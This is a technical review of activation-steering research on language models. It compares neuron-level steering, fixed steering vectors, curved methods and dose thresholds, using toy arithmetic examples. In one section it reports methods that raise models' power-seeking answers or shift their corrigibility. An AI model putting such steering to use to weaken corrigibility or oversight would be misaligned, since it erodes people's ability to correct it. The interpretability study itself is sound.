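For activation functions, the modified gradient is the function's output divided by its input. This is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point, whereas the ordinary gradient is the slope of the curve at that point. The difference matters for SiLU, a common activation function that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. At an input of −2, the curve slopes downwards with a gradient of −0.09. If the input is raised to 2, the ordinary gradient therefore predicts that the output will change by −0.36, but it actually rises by 2. The line from the origin has a slope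 of 0.12, which gives an estimate of 0.48. This has the right sign but is still much too small.

The modified gradient treats the divisor in normalization as a constant. It also halves the gradient through each factor of a product, in gates and in attention. For the product 3 × 3, ordinary gradient times activation assigns 9 to each factor, which totals 18 although the output is 9. Halving the gradients reduces the total to 9.

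These rules are good at dividing up the output a network already produces, but predicting the effect of a small change is a different task. In the toy model with both interventions at 0.5, halving the gradients lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 0.75, further from the true value of 2. This doesn't change the order of the two neurons, though, and DSI uses the estimate only to rank them. In a deep network, some paths pass through more products than others, so the rules do change the ranking. Without refinement, sets chosen with the modified gradient are sometimes less accurate than sets chosen with the ordinary one.

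### What a set of neurons can do that a steering vector can't

Changing one neuron usually amounts to adding a small steering vector, and the same is true of a whole set of neurons at one layer. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) treats a matrix multiplication Wx as a sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by one activation. Let x be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and let W project them to the residual stream. If we add δᵢ to each neuron i in the set, the block's output becomes

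W(x + δ) = Wx + Σ δᵢwᵢ

where wᵢ is the column that belongs to neuron i. The last term doesn't contain x, so it is a single steering vector for every prompt.

For instance, let two neurons have the columns (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, −1). Adding 2 to the first neuron and −1 to the second adds (2, −3, 5) to the stream. A researcher who adds (2, −3, 5) directly, just after the same attention block, gets the same output on every prompt, whatever the later layers do. So if the logit changes nonlinearly as one strengthens a single neuron, it also changes nonlinearly as one steers along that neuron's column.

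The equivalence often holds in the other direction too. A layer of Llama 3.2 (3B) has 24 × 128 = 3,072 of these neurons, and its residual stream has the same width. If the projection matrix is invertible, every steering vector added at that point corresponds to some setting of the layer's neurons, though usually one that changes all of them. Restricting the search to eight neurons therefore rules out most of the interventions available at that layer and adds no new ones.

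The extra normalization in Gemma 3 breaks this equivalence. Suppose the block's output has two coordinates and a neuron adds (2, 0) to it. On a prompt where the output was (1, 1), normalization turns the new value (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45), so the stream changes by (0.34, −0.55). On a prompt where the output was (2, 0), the new value (4, 0) has the same direction, so the stream doesn't change, and no fixed residual vector can produce both effects.

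In the other models, DSI gains its extra reach by acting at several layers. A small example shows why one vector at one layer can't always replace these interventions. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and a block between a lower and an upper layer adds max(0, h₁) to h₂. An intervention adds (2, 0) at the lower layer and (1, 0) at the upper one.

| Prompt | Stream at the lower layer | Final stream, unsteered | Final stream, steered | Change |
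|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| B | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |

The two prompts need different changes at the upper layer, so no fixed vector added there works for both. At the lower layer, only (3, −1) gives the right result on prompt A, but on prompt B it gives (0, −1) instead of (0, 0). To get both prompts right, the first change has to be made before the block and the second after it.

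This is the usual situation for DSI. At a set size of 64, Ernst and colleagues find the chosen neurons scattered over many heads, mostly in middle and later layers. An ordinary vector at each of those layers could still reproduce the result. Beaglehole and colleagues already steer with one vector per layer, although their vectors share a single coefficient. Except on Gemma 3, a method that can add any vector at every layer can therefore do everything DSI can.

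Once its search has finished, DSI adds the same amounts to the same neurons on every new prompt, just as a global direction does. If we list all 86,016 neurons of Llama 3.2 (3B) as the coordinates of one vector, DSI's intervention is a steering vector with at most n nonzero entries. DSI allows for nonlinear effects during the search, but it can't adjust the intervention when a new prompt puts the network at a different point on the curve.

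The remaining difference is how DSI finds its vector. With the mean-difference method, the researcher tests whether the vector produces the right answer only when tuning the layer and the strength. DSI tunes up to n strengths directly against the right answers. Any gain over a mean-difference vector could come from this optimisation, from the use of several layers or from the choice of neurons as the unit. Separating these explanations would require optimising an ordinary residual vector on the same data with the same objective. Ernst and colleagues cite LoFiT, an existing method that optimises vectors by training constant additions to selected attention heads, though they class it with the methods that work along global directions.

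*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) offers some evidence that optimising over several layers can work well without selecting neurons. It derives a first-order equivalence between changing a model's weights and changing its activations, and uses it to decide where to intervene. Interventions on the output of whole blocks, across layers, came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% as many parameters. But the paper acknowledges that its experiments don't separate the effect of where it intervenes from the effect of using many layers, and that the equivalence may fail when the changes are large.

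Neuron-level methods go beyond steering vectors when they multiply activations instead of adding to them. Multiplying a neuron's activation a by 1.5 adds 0.5a, which varies with the prompt. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) steers vision-language models, which take images as well as text, by learning a separate scaling factor for each of a small group of neurons. On two models, this worked better than scaling random neurons and better than a grid search over a single factor for the whole group. The learned factors also improved results on three benchmarks they were not fitted to. The paper concludes that neuron-wise scaling is necessary to make full use of these neurons. That is a strong reading of the comparison, since tuning many factors instead of one was likely to give some advantage. The results do support the weaker claim that a single shared factor leaves room for improvement.

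### Superposition and the choice of unit

A different objection is that neurons are the wrong thing to set. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* observes that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. Superposition would explain this. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, it has to spread each feature over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features.

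Suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. Adding 1 to the second neuron raises B by 0.87 but lowers C by the same amount. No change to a single neuron raises B without changing another feature. Even adding B's own direction, which raises B by 1, lowers A and C by 0.5 each.

The objection is therefore strongest against setting neurons one at a time. Any direction is a combination of neurons, so a method that sets enough of them together can produce it. But DSI sets very few. Suppose a layer spreads a feature evenly over 3,072 neurons. The best vector built from 8 of them has a cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the feature's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If features were spread this evenly, setting a few neurons should have almost no effect,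 so the strength of the objection depends largely on how many neurons a behaviour involves.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, counted them for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the parents". They rank the feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated influence on the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They keep the top k neurons running normally and fix all the other feed-forward neurons at their average activations. They then measure how much of the logit difference survives:

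faithfulness = (difference with the top k − difference with none) / (difference in the full model − difference with none)

For example, the full model might give the right verb a logit 4 higher than the wrong verb. If that gap is 0 when every feed-forward neuron is fixed at its average, and 3.8 when all but the top k are fixed, then faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also run the reverse test, fixing only the top k at their averages, which should eliminate the gap.

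About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. The model has 458,752 feed-forward neurons (32 layers × 14,336), and Arora and colleagues count each one separately at every token of the sentence. They also found that circuits built from neurons were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Researchers had developed sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were too entangled to study.

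The 200 neurons account for what changes when the subject changes from singular to plural. But the other neurons still contribute their average activations, and attention still runs as usual.

Arora and colleagues also steered with neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups. They multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, scaling one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. These neurons have recognizable roles, but the researchers chose them by hand from a much larger set.

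The result from Arora and colleagues is evidence against the claim that neurons are always the wrong unit, but it supports DSI less than it seems to. They studied neurons inside the feed-forward block. When they instead described the block by its output, after the projection to the residual stream, they needed about 100 times as many units. So the choice of coordinates matters a great deal, and the architecture gives no special status to the coordinates DSI works on, which are those of attention-head outputs.

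Ernst and colleagues find that DSI's choices overlap between related tasks. Of the 32 neurons it chose for turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen 3 (8B), 23 were also among the 2,048 it chose for copying a word. Random choices would share less than one neuron on average. But this overlap could also appear in other coordinates. One could test this by rotating the coordinates of each head's output, undoing the rotation in the next matrix, and running DSI again. If DSI worked with just as few rotated coordinates, its success would not depend on neurons.

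The experiments on verb agreement also weaken the case for iterative search. Arora and colleagues chose their neurons with a single backward pass, using a modified gradient very similar to DSI's, and did not refine the set afterwards. They also tried integrated gradients, which takes some curvature into account by averaging the gradient at ten points as a neuron's activation moves from one value to another. It did worse in almost all settings. A one-time linear estimate can evidently find neurons that are sufficient for a behaviour the model already shows. Producing a behaviour that the prompt doesn't ask for, as DSI aims to do, is harder and may require larger changes, and linear estimates are less reliable for larger changes.

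Training can also make a model's neurons easier to set individually. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) train models that keep only the 64 largest coordinates of each token's hidden state and set the rest to zero, in every layer except the last two. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state, so steering one means adding a vector with a single nonzero entry. When they added a constant to a neuron that responds to the word "work", a story beginning "Once upon a time" turned to power plants and engines. Steering a neuron for numbers produced little more than strings of number words.

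This makes the models perform worse. In the largest pair of models, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as just a few points. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports a similar trade-off for models whose training forces most weights to zero. Their circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, but making the weights sparser reduces capability.

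## The view that concepts are curved or vary with context

DSI adds the same amounts to its chosen neurons on every prompt. Some researchers think this uniformity is the real problem with both DSI and ordinary steering vectors. They argue that the change needed to produce a behaviour differs between prompts, or follows a curve through activation space. If so, no single straight direction will fit, however individual neurons respond.

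### One vector, different effects

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering often has the opposite of the intended effect on individual prompts. Mostly the same behaviours were hard to steer in Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, which suggests the difficulty depends more on the behaviour, or on the questions that test for it, than on the model.

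Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each of 36 behaviours they computed a mean-difference vector at layer 13 from 250 training pairs, then added it at strength 1 on 500 new multiple-choice questions. They measured how far steering changed

logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer

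which is the log-odds if we consider only those two answers. Steering raised this difference by 1.30 on average but lowered it on 33.2% of the questions. For individual behaviours, the share that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50%.

This is a problem for the linear readout that Bigelow and colleagues assume, in which a vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt. Their close fits don't show that the shift is the same on every prompt, because they come from averages over prompts.

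A linear readout can produce opposite effects when the matching answer is A on some questions and B on others, because a vector that raises the logit of A will help on the former and hurt on the latter. Tan and colleagues found that models are easier to steer towards certain answer positions or tokens. But this effect alone would produce only two sizes of shift within a behaviour, and it explained only part of the variation they saw.

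### When the training examples disagree

Averaging steering vectors across prompts can cancel them out. Suppose a stream has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and the output is f = h₁ × h₂. The stream is (0, 1) on prompt P and (0, −1) on prompt Q, so f is 0 on both. To raise f to 2 by changing h₁, we have to add (2, 0) on P and (−2, 0) on Q. The mean of these changes is (0, 0), so steering with it has no effect. Adding (2, 0) on both prompts would raise f to 2 on P but lower it to −2 on Q.

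Braun and colleagues measured how far real training pairs disagree by computing the cosine similarity between each pair's difference in activations and the steering vector. They ranked the 36 behaviours by how well steering worked and averaged the similarities in groups of six.

| Steerability rank | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 1–6 (most steerable) | 0.48 |
| 7–12 | 0.42 |
| 13–18 | 0.34 |
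| 19–24 | 0.29 |
| 25–30 | 0.26 |
| 31–36 (least steerable) | 0.19 |

Braun's thesis, which extends the paper, reports that behaviours with higher agreement had significantly larger average effects and significantly fewer questions that moved the wrong way, by Spearman's rank correlation. Even the least steerable group has some shared direction, since 250 mutually perpendicular differences of equal length would each have a similarity of only about 0.06 with their mean.

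Part of the link between similarity and effect size follows from how the steering vector is computed. Vectors that point in different directions have a short average, and Braun and colleagues add that average without rescaling it. If the differences all have the same length, their mean similarity with the steering vector equals the steering vector's length divided by that shared length. A similarity of 0.48 then means that the steering vector is about half as long as a typical difference, and 0.19 means about a fifth as long. In Braun's thesis, a typical difference is indeed about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The least steerable behaviours therefore also got the weakest push. This does not explain why more of their questions moved the wrong way, since shortening a vector doesn't reverse it.

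Low agreement also doesn't prove that a behaviour lacks a direction. For example, one coordinate might encode the answer letter and another the behaviour. The difference between the positive and negative activations might then be (2, 1) when A is the matching answer and (−2, 1) when B is. The mean of these differences is (0, 1), which is the behaviour's direction, yet each difference has a similarity of only 0.45 with it. Braun and colleagues recorded activations at the answer letter, so the letter probably contributed to the disagreement in their data.

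Their experiments with other training prompts also make agreement among the training differences harder to interpret. In one version, they replaced the answer letter with an instruction before the question that either encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The training differences then agreed closely. For most behaviours, vectors made from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector made from all the pairs. But 29.2% of test questions still moved the wrong way, almost as many as before. All the pairs for a behaviour share the same two instructions, so the agreement may mainly reflect the wording of those instructions.

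Across seven types of training prompt, steering vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but worked about equally well. Braun interprets them as different linear approximations of one nonlinear behaviour. The result is also consistent with a linear readout. For example, the vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.04, but both have the same effect on an output that depends only on the first coordinate.

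### Separation and crowding

Braun and colleagues also tested whether positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. They projected both sets onto the line through their means and computed

d′ = distance between the means / typical standard deviation around them

If the means lie at −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives d′ = 4 and little overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1 and heavy overlap. The two sets were cleanly separated for a corrigibility dataset but overlapped for belief in average utilitarianism. Like agreement, d′ correlated significantly with the size and reliability of the steering effect.

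Braun then trained linear classifiers on the activations and found directions along which even the unreliable behaviours overlapped very little. This doesn't establish whether a better straight direction exists, because the classifiers were tested on the same activations they were trained on. There were 1,000 activations per behaviour in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, even with random labels.

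Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well, but acknowledges that correlations cannot prove this. The results also come from only one model and only multiple-choice questions.

Crowding among features may weaken steering even without curvature. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studies sparse autoencoder features, each of which is a straight direction. Its strongest result, from one condition in a 9-billion-parameter model, was a rank correlation of −0.49 between a feature's steerability and its similarity to its nearest neighbour. Features with close neighbours therefore tended to be harder to steer, as one might expect under superposition, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

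### Steering along a curve

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that activations lie on a curved surface and that a long straight step leaves it. To follow the surface, they use kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation after adding nonlinear combinations of the coordinates. Here, these are products of two or three coordinates, including squares and cubes. They map an activation into the new space, add a fixed multiple of the direction between the two class means in that space, and map the result back approximately. They then restore the part of the original activation that the mapping lost.

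A fixed step in the new space can change the original activation by different amounts, depending on where it starts. Suppose the mapping squares a positive activation, and steering adds 5 to the square. An activation of 2 becomes √9 = 3, an increase of 1, but an activation of 10 becomes √105 ≈ 10.25, an increase of about 0.25. With many coordinates, the direction of the change can also depend on the starting point.

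In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for a straight mean-difference vector. For wealth-seeking, the gains were 28 and 15 points. The straight vector did slightly better for corrigibility (21 against 17 points) and much better for rudeness in free text, where another language model scored the answers. In Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, the curved method raised corrigibility by 93.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the straight vector.

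Over eight traits and two models, the curved method won ten comparisons, lost five and tied one, although Raval and colleagues describe their improvements as consistent. The straight vector had almost no effect on any of the four multiple-choice behaviours in Phi-3.5-mini, so the large gaps there may partly reflect a weak baseline.

The direct evidence for curvature is less convincing than the best of these results. Raval and colleagues train autoencoders that compress each activation into a short code and reconstruct the activation from that code. They divide the distance between two activations along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their codes, and treat ratios far from 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But a decoder that multiplies every code by 5 would give a ratio of 5 on a flat surface.

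Raval and colleagues also divided the activations from the corrigibility dataset into clusters and found that each cluster had its own best steering direction. They present this as an explanation of why curved steering works, although the straight vector did better for corrigibility in Llama. The rank correlation between the curved method's step size and the distance between paired activations is more informative. It was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, and the curved method did better on all three in Llama. For corrigibility it was −0.42. They suggest using this correlation to decide in advance which method to apply.

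### Paths through days and months

The evidence for curvature is stronger for concepts with a natural order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve is a loop for days and months and has two ends for letters and ages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities.

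A toy example with seasons shows how steering along a curve differs from steering along a straight line. Spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Each season's logit is the activation's dot product with that season's position, so the readout is linear. A straight path from spring to autumn passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from all four seasons, and the top answer jumps from spring to autumn there. If the path instead follows the circle through summer, summer is the top answer in the middle.

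Wurgaft and colleagues saw similar jumps in the real model. They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along either a straight line between two averages or the fitted curve. In the table, the correlations measure how well distances between activations match distances along the curve of outputs. The deviations measure how far the steered outputs strayed from that curve, summed along the path.

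| Task | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked in reverse, starting from a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that produce it. For weekdays, the paths they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight paths. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. They searched within part of the subspace they had used to fit the curve, which may have helped them find similar paths, but the search target depended only on the outputs.

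The method also works for two-dimensional concepts. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a model long word sequences generated by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, where each grid position had its own word. They fitted a surface to the model's activations and could then steer along the rows or the columns almost independently.

These results bear only indirectly on ordinary steering vectors. Steering along either path replaces the activation, whereas an ordinary steering vector is added to it. The two paths also end at the same point and differ only in between, so the curved path is useful for moving gradually from Monday to Friday through the other days but has no advantage when the goal is just the answer "Friday".

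Addition changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Adding (3, 0) to (0, 4) gives (3, 4), which turns the activation by about 37 degrees and lengthens it from 4 to 5. Setting the angle and length separately would allow the same turn at the original length, giving (2.4, 3.2). Normalization removes the extra length from the next block's input, but the residual stream keeps it, so later blocks' additions have less effect on the stream's direction.

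### Letting the prompt set the vector

A researcher can also keep a straight direction and let the strength depend on the activation:

h ← h + α(h)v

Suppose two prompts have values of 1 and 4 along the steering direction, and the behaviour needs a value of 5. A method that moves both to 5 adds 4 to the first and 1 to the second. A vector of fixed length adds the same amount to both, so it has to overshoot on one or fall short on the other. Raval and colleagues describe an earlier method that learns a gate to set the steering strength at each token, based on how closely the token's activation aligns with the target attribute.

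If Braun is right, adjusting the strength will often not be enough. The lengths of the training differences varied by similar relative amounts for reliable and unreliable behaviours, and the clearer contrast was in their directions. When the mean difference is zero, as on P and Q, no strength can rescue it. The method then has to compute the whole vector from the activation:

h ← h + v(h)

For P and Q, v(h) = (2h₂, 0) adds the right change on each.

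More flexible steering methods have more to learn. According to Braun's thesis, a constant vector may be too simple to fit the behaviour, but a very flexible function can fit its training examples and fail on new ones. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs, whereas Raval and colleagues generated datasets of 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for their curved method.

### Representation or computation

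Ernst and colleagues, who take the neuron view, attribute steering failures to the computation after the intervention, where gates, attention and normalization combine changes nonlinearly. Braun, Raval, Wurgaft and their colleagues take the geometric view and attribute the failures to how concepts are laid out in the activations.

But a curved layout alone can't explain why the same vector helps on one prompt and hurts on another. If the readout were linear, adding the vector would have the same effect on both, however the activations were arranged. So, apart from the complication with answer letters, the effect can vary between prompts only if some computation after the intervention is nonlinear. The layout still matters because it determines where on that nonlinear function each prompt's activation lies before steering.

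We can explain P and Q by saying either that the direction for raising f reverses with context, or that the stream represents h₁ and h₂ linearly and a later gate multiplies them. Adding (2h₂, 0) works in both cases, so the success of a context-dependent method doesn't show which explanation is right.

Adding the fixed vector (2, 2) works on both prompts. It turns P into (2, 3) and Q into (2, 1), so f rises to 6 and 2. Taking the mean difference did not produce this vector, but an optimiser that changes both coordinates together and checks the output could find it. Because the vector changes the context, h₂, as well as h₁, it could disturb any other behaviour that depends on h₂. Raval and colleagues compare their curved method only with mean-difference vectors, so their results don't show whether an optimised fixed vector would have done as well.

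Successful steering along a curve is also hard to interpret because staying close to natural activations could help for two reasons. The concept itself may follow the curve, or the later layers may behave unpredictably on activations unlike the natural ones they learned to process, which would be a fault in the computation. The experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues come closest to isolating the representation, because intervening at layer 28 of the model's 32 leaves only a few layers to distort the result, and because the seasons example shows that the jumps can occur even with a linear readout.

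## Whether a neuron's effect grows in proportion to strength

If the later layers respond linearly to the residual stream, strengthening one neuron should change the logit of the correct answer in proportion to the added strength, regardless of where concepts are represented in the model. Ernst and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.2 (3B) on translating English words into French. They randomly sampled neurons from the 16 with the largest first-order estimates and strengthened them one at a time, without DSI's refinement step. They measured strength in multiples of d, the neuron's usual difference between prompts with and without worked examples, and averaged the logit of the correct French token over 100 new prompts without examples.

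Some neurons lowered the logit, even though the estimates had predicted a rise. The logit also changed nonlinearly with strength, and the best strength varied substantially between neurons. A straight line is highest at one end of the tested range, so this variation suggests that some curves peak inside that range.

The bends are better evidence against proportionality than the wrong signs. DSI ranks neurons by its modified gradient, which can have the wrong sign even for a tiny change. In the earlier SiLU example, the true gradient was −0.09 and the modified one 0.12. A neuron whose effect is a straight line sloping downwards could therefore rank near the top, but the ranking can't make a straight line curve. Averaging over prompts can't either, because the average of 100 straight lines is a straight line. Averaging could have hidden some curvature, though, if the logit bends upwards on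 some prompts and downwards on others.

The sweep covers one task, one model and a handful of neurons, all from the top of a ranking. Ernst and colleagues present it as an illustration, and it doesn't show how common nonlinear effects are among the model's other 86,000 neurons.

### What one shared strength costs

In the earlier example of two neurons that peak at different strengths, using one multiplier for both lost only a tenth of the possible effect, but the loss can be larger. Suppose that multiplying the usual changes of two neurons by s shifts the logit by 2s − s² for neuron A and 2s − s²/3 for neuron B, and that the two effects add.

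| Multiplier s | Effect of A | Effect of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.197 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Neuron A has its largest effect, 1, at a multiplier of 1, and neuron B has its largest effect, 3, at a multiplier of 3. Tuning them separately gives a total effect of 4. The best shared multiplier, 1.5, gives a total of 3, a quarter less. At a shared multiplier of 3, the two effects cancel out.

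Both neurons start with a gradient of 2, so a first-order estimate gives the same effect for both. At a multiplier of 0.1, their actual effects differ by less than 4%, and sharing a multiplier works almost as well as using separate ones. Sharing does noticeably worse only when the steering is strong enough for the curves to diverge.

A fixed steering vector could also reach 4, but it would have to move neuron A by its usual difference and neuron B by three times its usual difference. A mean-difference vector doesn't have those proportions.

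### How a helpful neuron can become harmful

By contrast, *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing the facts a model has stored, states as a theorem that a feed-forward neuron contributes its activation times a fixed number to each logit, independently of the other neurons. The formula leaves out the final normalization but otherwise correctly divides up the logit after a run. It doesn't predict what happens when a researcher changes the activation, because later neurons respond to the change.

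Suppose a neuron with activation a adds 2a to the logit, and a later neuron with activation max(0, a − 1) subtracts three times its activation. The logit is 0 at a = 0, 2 at a = 1, and 4 − 3 = 1 at a = 2. Strengthening the earlier neuron first raises the logit and then lowers it, even though the logit is always the sum of the two contributions, as the theorem requires.

Normalization can produce the same shape without any later neuron. Suppose the residual stream has length 1 and gives the correct token a logit of 4. We add t units of a neuron's write vector, which is perpendicular to the stream and worth 3 per unit. If the model then rescales the result to length 1, the logit is

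(4 + 3t) / √(1 + t²)

This starts at 4 when t = 0, peaks at 5 when t = 0.75, then falls to 4.47 at t = 2 and 3.73 at t = 5. Past t ≈ 3.4 it is below its starting value, so the neuron has a net harmful effect, because its output reduces the contribution of the rest of the stream, which already favoured the right answer.

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, builds an account of single-neuron steering on this geometry. The work is a single-author preprint from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and concerns feed-forward neurons, whereas Ernst and colleagues study attention-head outputs. Let r be the stream, v the neuron's write vector and t the amount of v added. Liu measures the dose relative to the stream:

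g = t × (length of v) / (length of r)

Because normalization keeps only the direction of the stream, what matters is how far the addition turns it towards v. If v and r start out perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between the steered stream and v is

g / √(1 + g²)

The cosine, which cannot exceed 1, is 0.45 at a dose of g = 0.5, 0.71 at g = 1 and 0.89 at g = 2. The first half unit of dose adds 0.45, the next half unit adds 0.26, and the whole unit after that adds only 0.19.

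Liu found that this formula matched measurements in six models to two decimal places. The formula follows from trigonometry if write vectors are nearly perpendicular to the stream, so the match confirms that they are. The match doesn't show how the model's behaviour depends on the angle. The cosine also doesn't measure the added length, which still affects later layers.

### Triggers and collapse

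Liu describes behaviour with two thresholds on the cosine. The behaviour switches at the trigger, and the text breaks down into repetition or nonsense at the collapse ceiling. A neuron can control a behaviour only if its trigger lies below the ceiling. Liu concedes that this is close to a definition, so the account is useful only if it can predict the thresholds in advance.

Liu strengthened one neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on sums of the form "a+b=" and checked the answers exactly. The model kept adding until the cosine reached about 0.3 (a dose of about 0.31), then switched sharply to multiplying. Its output began to break down at a cosine of about 0.75 (a dose of about 1.13). A neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switched English output to Chinese on all 12 prompts, and Liu puts the trigger for both kinds of switch near 0.3.

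Groups of neurons can show a threshold too. To suppress the neurons associated with particular languages, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) set their activations to a fixed value. In Mistral-Nemo, values from 0 to −2 did not produce the required effect, and the paper used −2.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, 0 was not enough, and the paper used −1.

A sudden switch in the model's output is weak evidence that the logits respond nonlinearly. Suppose that at strength g the correct sum has a logit of 5 and the product has a logit of 2 + 10g. If the model always prints the token with the higher logit, it gives the sum below g = 0.3 and the product above it, even though both logits are linear in g.

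Liu strengthened 24 random neurons in each of six models. In the five Qwen and Llama models, the average dose at which the text broke down ranged from 1.37 to 1.65, or a cosine of 0.81 to 0.86. Since the neurons were random, the breaking point seems to depend mainly on how much the researcher adds, and less on what the neuron does.

Gemma 3 broke down at a dose of only 0.31. Liu attributes this to its residual stream having almost all its length in a single dimension. An addition that is small compared with the whole stream can then be large compared with everything outside that dimension. Gemma 3 also normalizes the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the stream, so a single neuron can't push the cosine past 0.19, however strongly it fires, and its effect levels off before the text breaks down.

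Liu then made predictions for 15 new neurons in five models before strengthening the neurons. All 15 were linked to safety behaviours, so the test doesn't cover the language and arithmetic cases. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 for neurons in the first four-fifths of the network. With a trigger at 0.3 and a ceiling near 0.83, an error of 0.14 is about a quarter of the usable range.

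The predictions of whether a neuron could control the behaviour at all were correct for 11 of the 15 neurons. Guessing "yes" every time would have been correct for 10, so Liu treats the error on the ceiling as the main result. But on the cosine scale the predicted ceiling is nearly constant for each model family, with a small adjustment for depth, so an accurate prediction mostly shows that the constant carries over to new neurons. The account is better at predicting when a neuron's effect must end than when it begins, because Liu estimates the trigger from the type of behaviour and cannot yet derive it from the weights.

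Two of the 15 neurons, both near the end of the Qwen networks, had no effect at any strength that left the text coherent. Liu's explanation is that too few layers remained to act on the change. Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors failed in late layers, which supports the idea that such effects depend on computation in the layers that follow.

### Whether gradients pick the wrong neurons

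Liu also argues that ranking neurons by gradient tends to put the controlling neurons near the bottom. One reason is that the gradient score grows with the length of a neuron's write vector, so neurons with long write vectors rank high, even though they reach the collapse ceiling at smaller activations.

The other reason is curvature. Suppose one neuron changes the logit by δ² and another changes it by δ. At δ = 0 their gradients are 0 and 1, so the second neuron ranks higher. But at δ = 3 the first neuron changes the logit by 9, while the second changes it by only 3.

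The arithmetic neuron seems to be such a case. In a pool of 61 neurons, its gradient ranked last and was no larger than noise, while its second-order term ranked first. However, Liu took the gradient for the next token only, and the switch to multiplication develops over several tokens, so some of the mismatch could come from measuring the wrong token. The language neuron is more convincing evidence because its gradient was in the bottom few percent even though the switch to Chinese can show up in the first token.

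Ranking by the second-order term didn't solve the problem. When Liu scanned 200 neurons this way for the arithmetic switch, the top candidates in Qwen had no effect on their own.

DSI's results show that gradients can still be a useful starting point. Ernst and colleagues took the 64 neurons with the largest first-order estimates in Llama 3.2 (3B) and tuned one multiplier for all of them. On six tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, such as naming capitals, average accuracy rose from 2% to 66%. It reached 65% when they used the ordinary gradient instead of the modified one.

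These findings conflict less than they seem to. DSI multiplies the gradient by d, so a neuron that hardly responds to the task ranks low even if its write vector is long. Liu's recommended screening method ranks neurons by how much their activations differ between contrasting prompts, which amounts to using the size of d without the gradient. DSI also needs 64 neurons that help when combined, whereas Liu looks for a single neuron that can switch a behaviour alone. Liu limits the claim to local gradients for the next token, leaving open whether better gradient methods would find the neurons that these gradients miss.

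A neuron whose effect is δ² would still get an estimate of zero from DSI. The refinement step can recover it because nine of its ten runs start from small random multipliers. At δ = 0.3, for example, the neuron's gradient is 0.6, so the search can detect its effect. A search that always started from zero would leave the neuron unchanged, because its gradient there is zero.

### How whole steering vectors respond to strength

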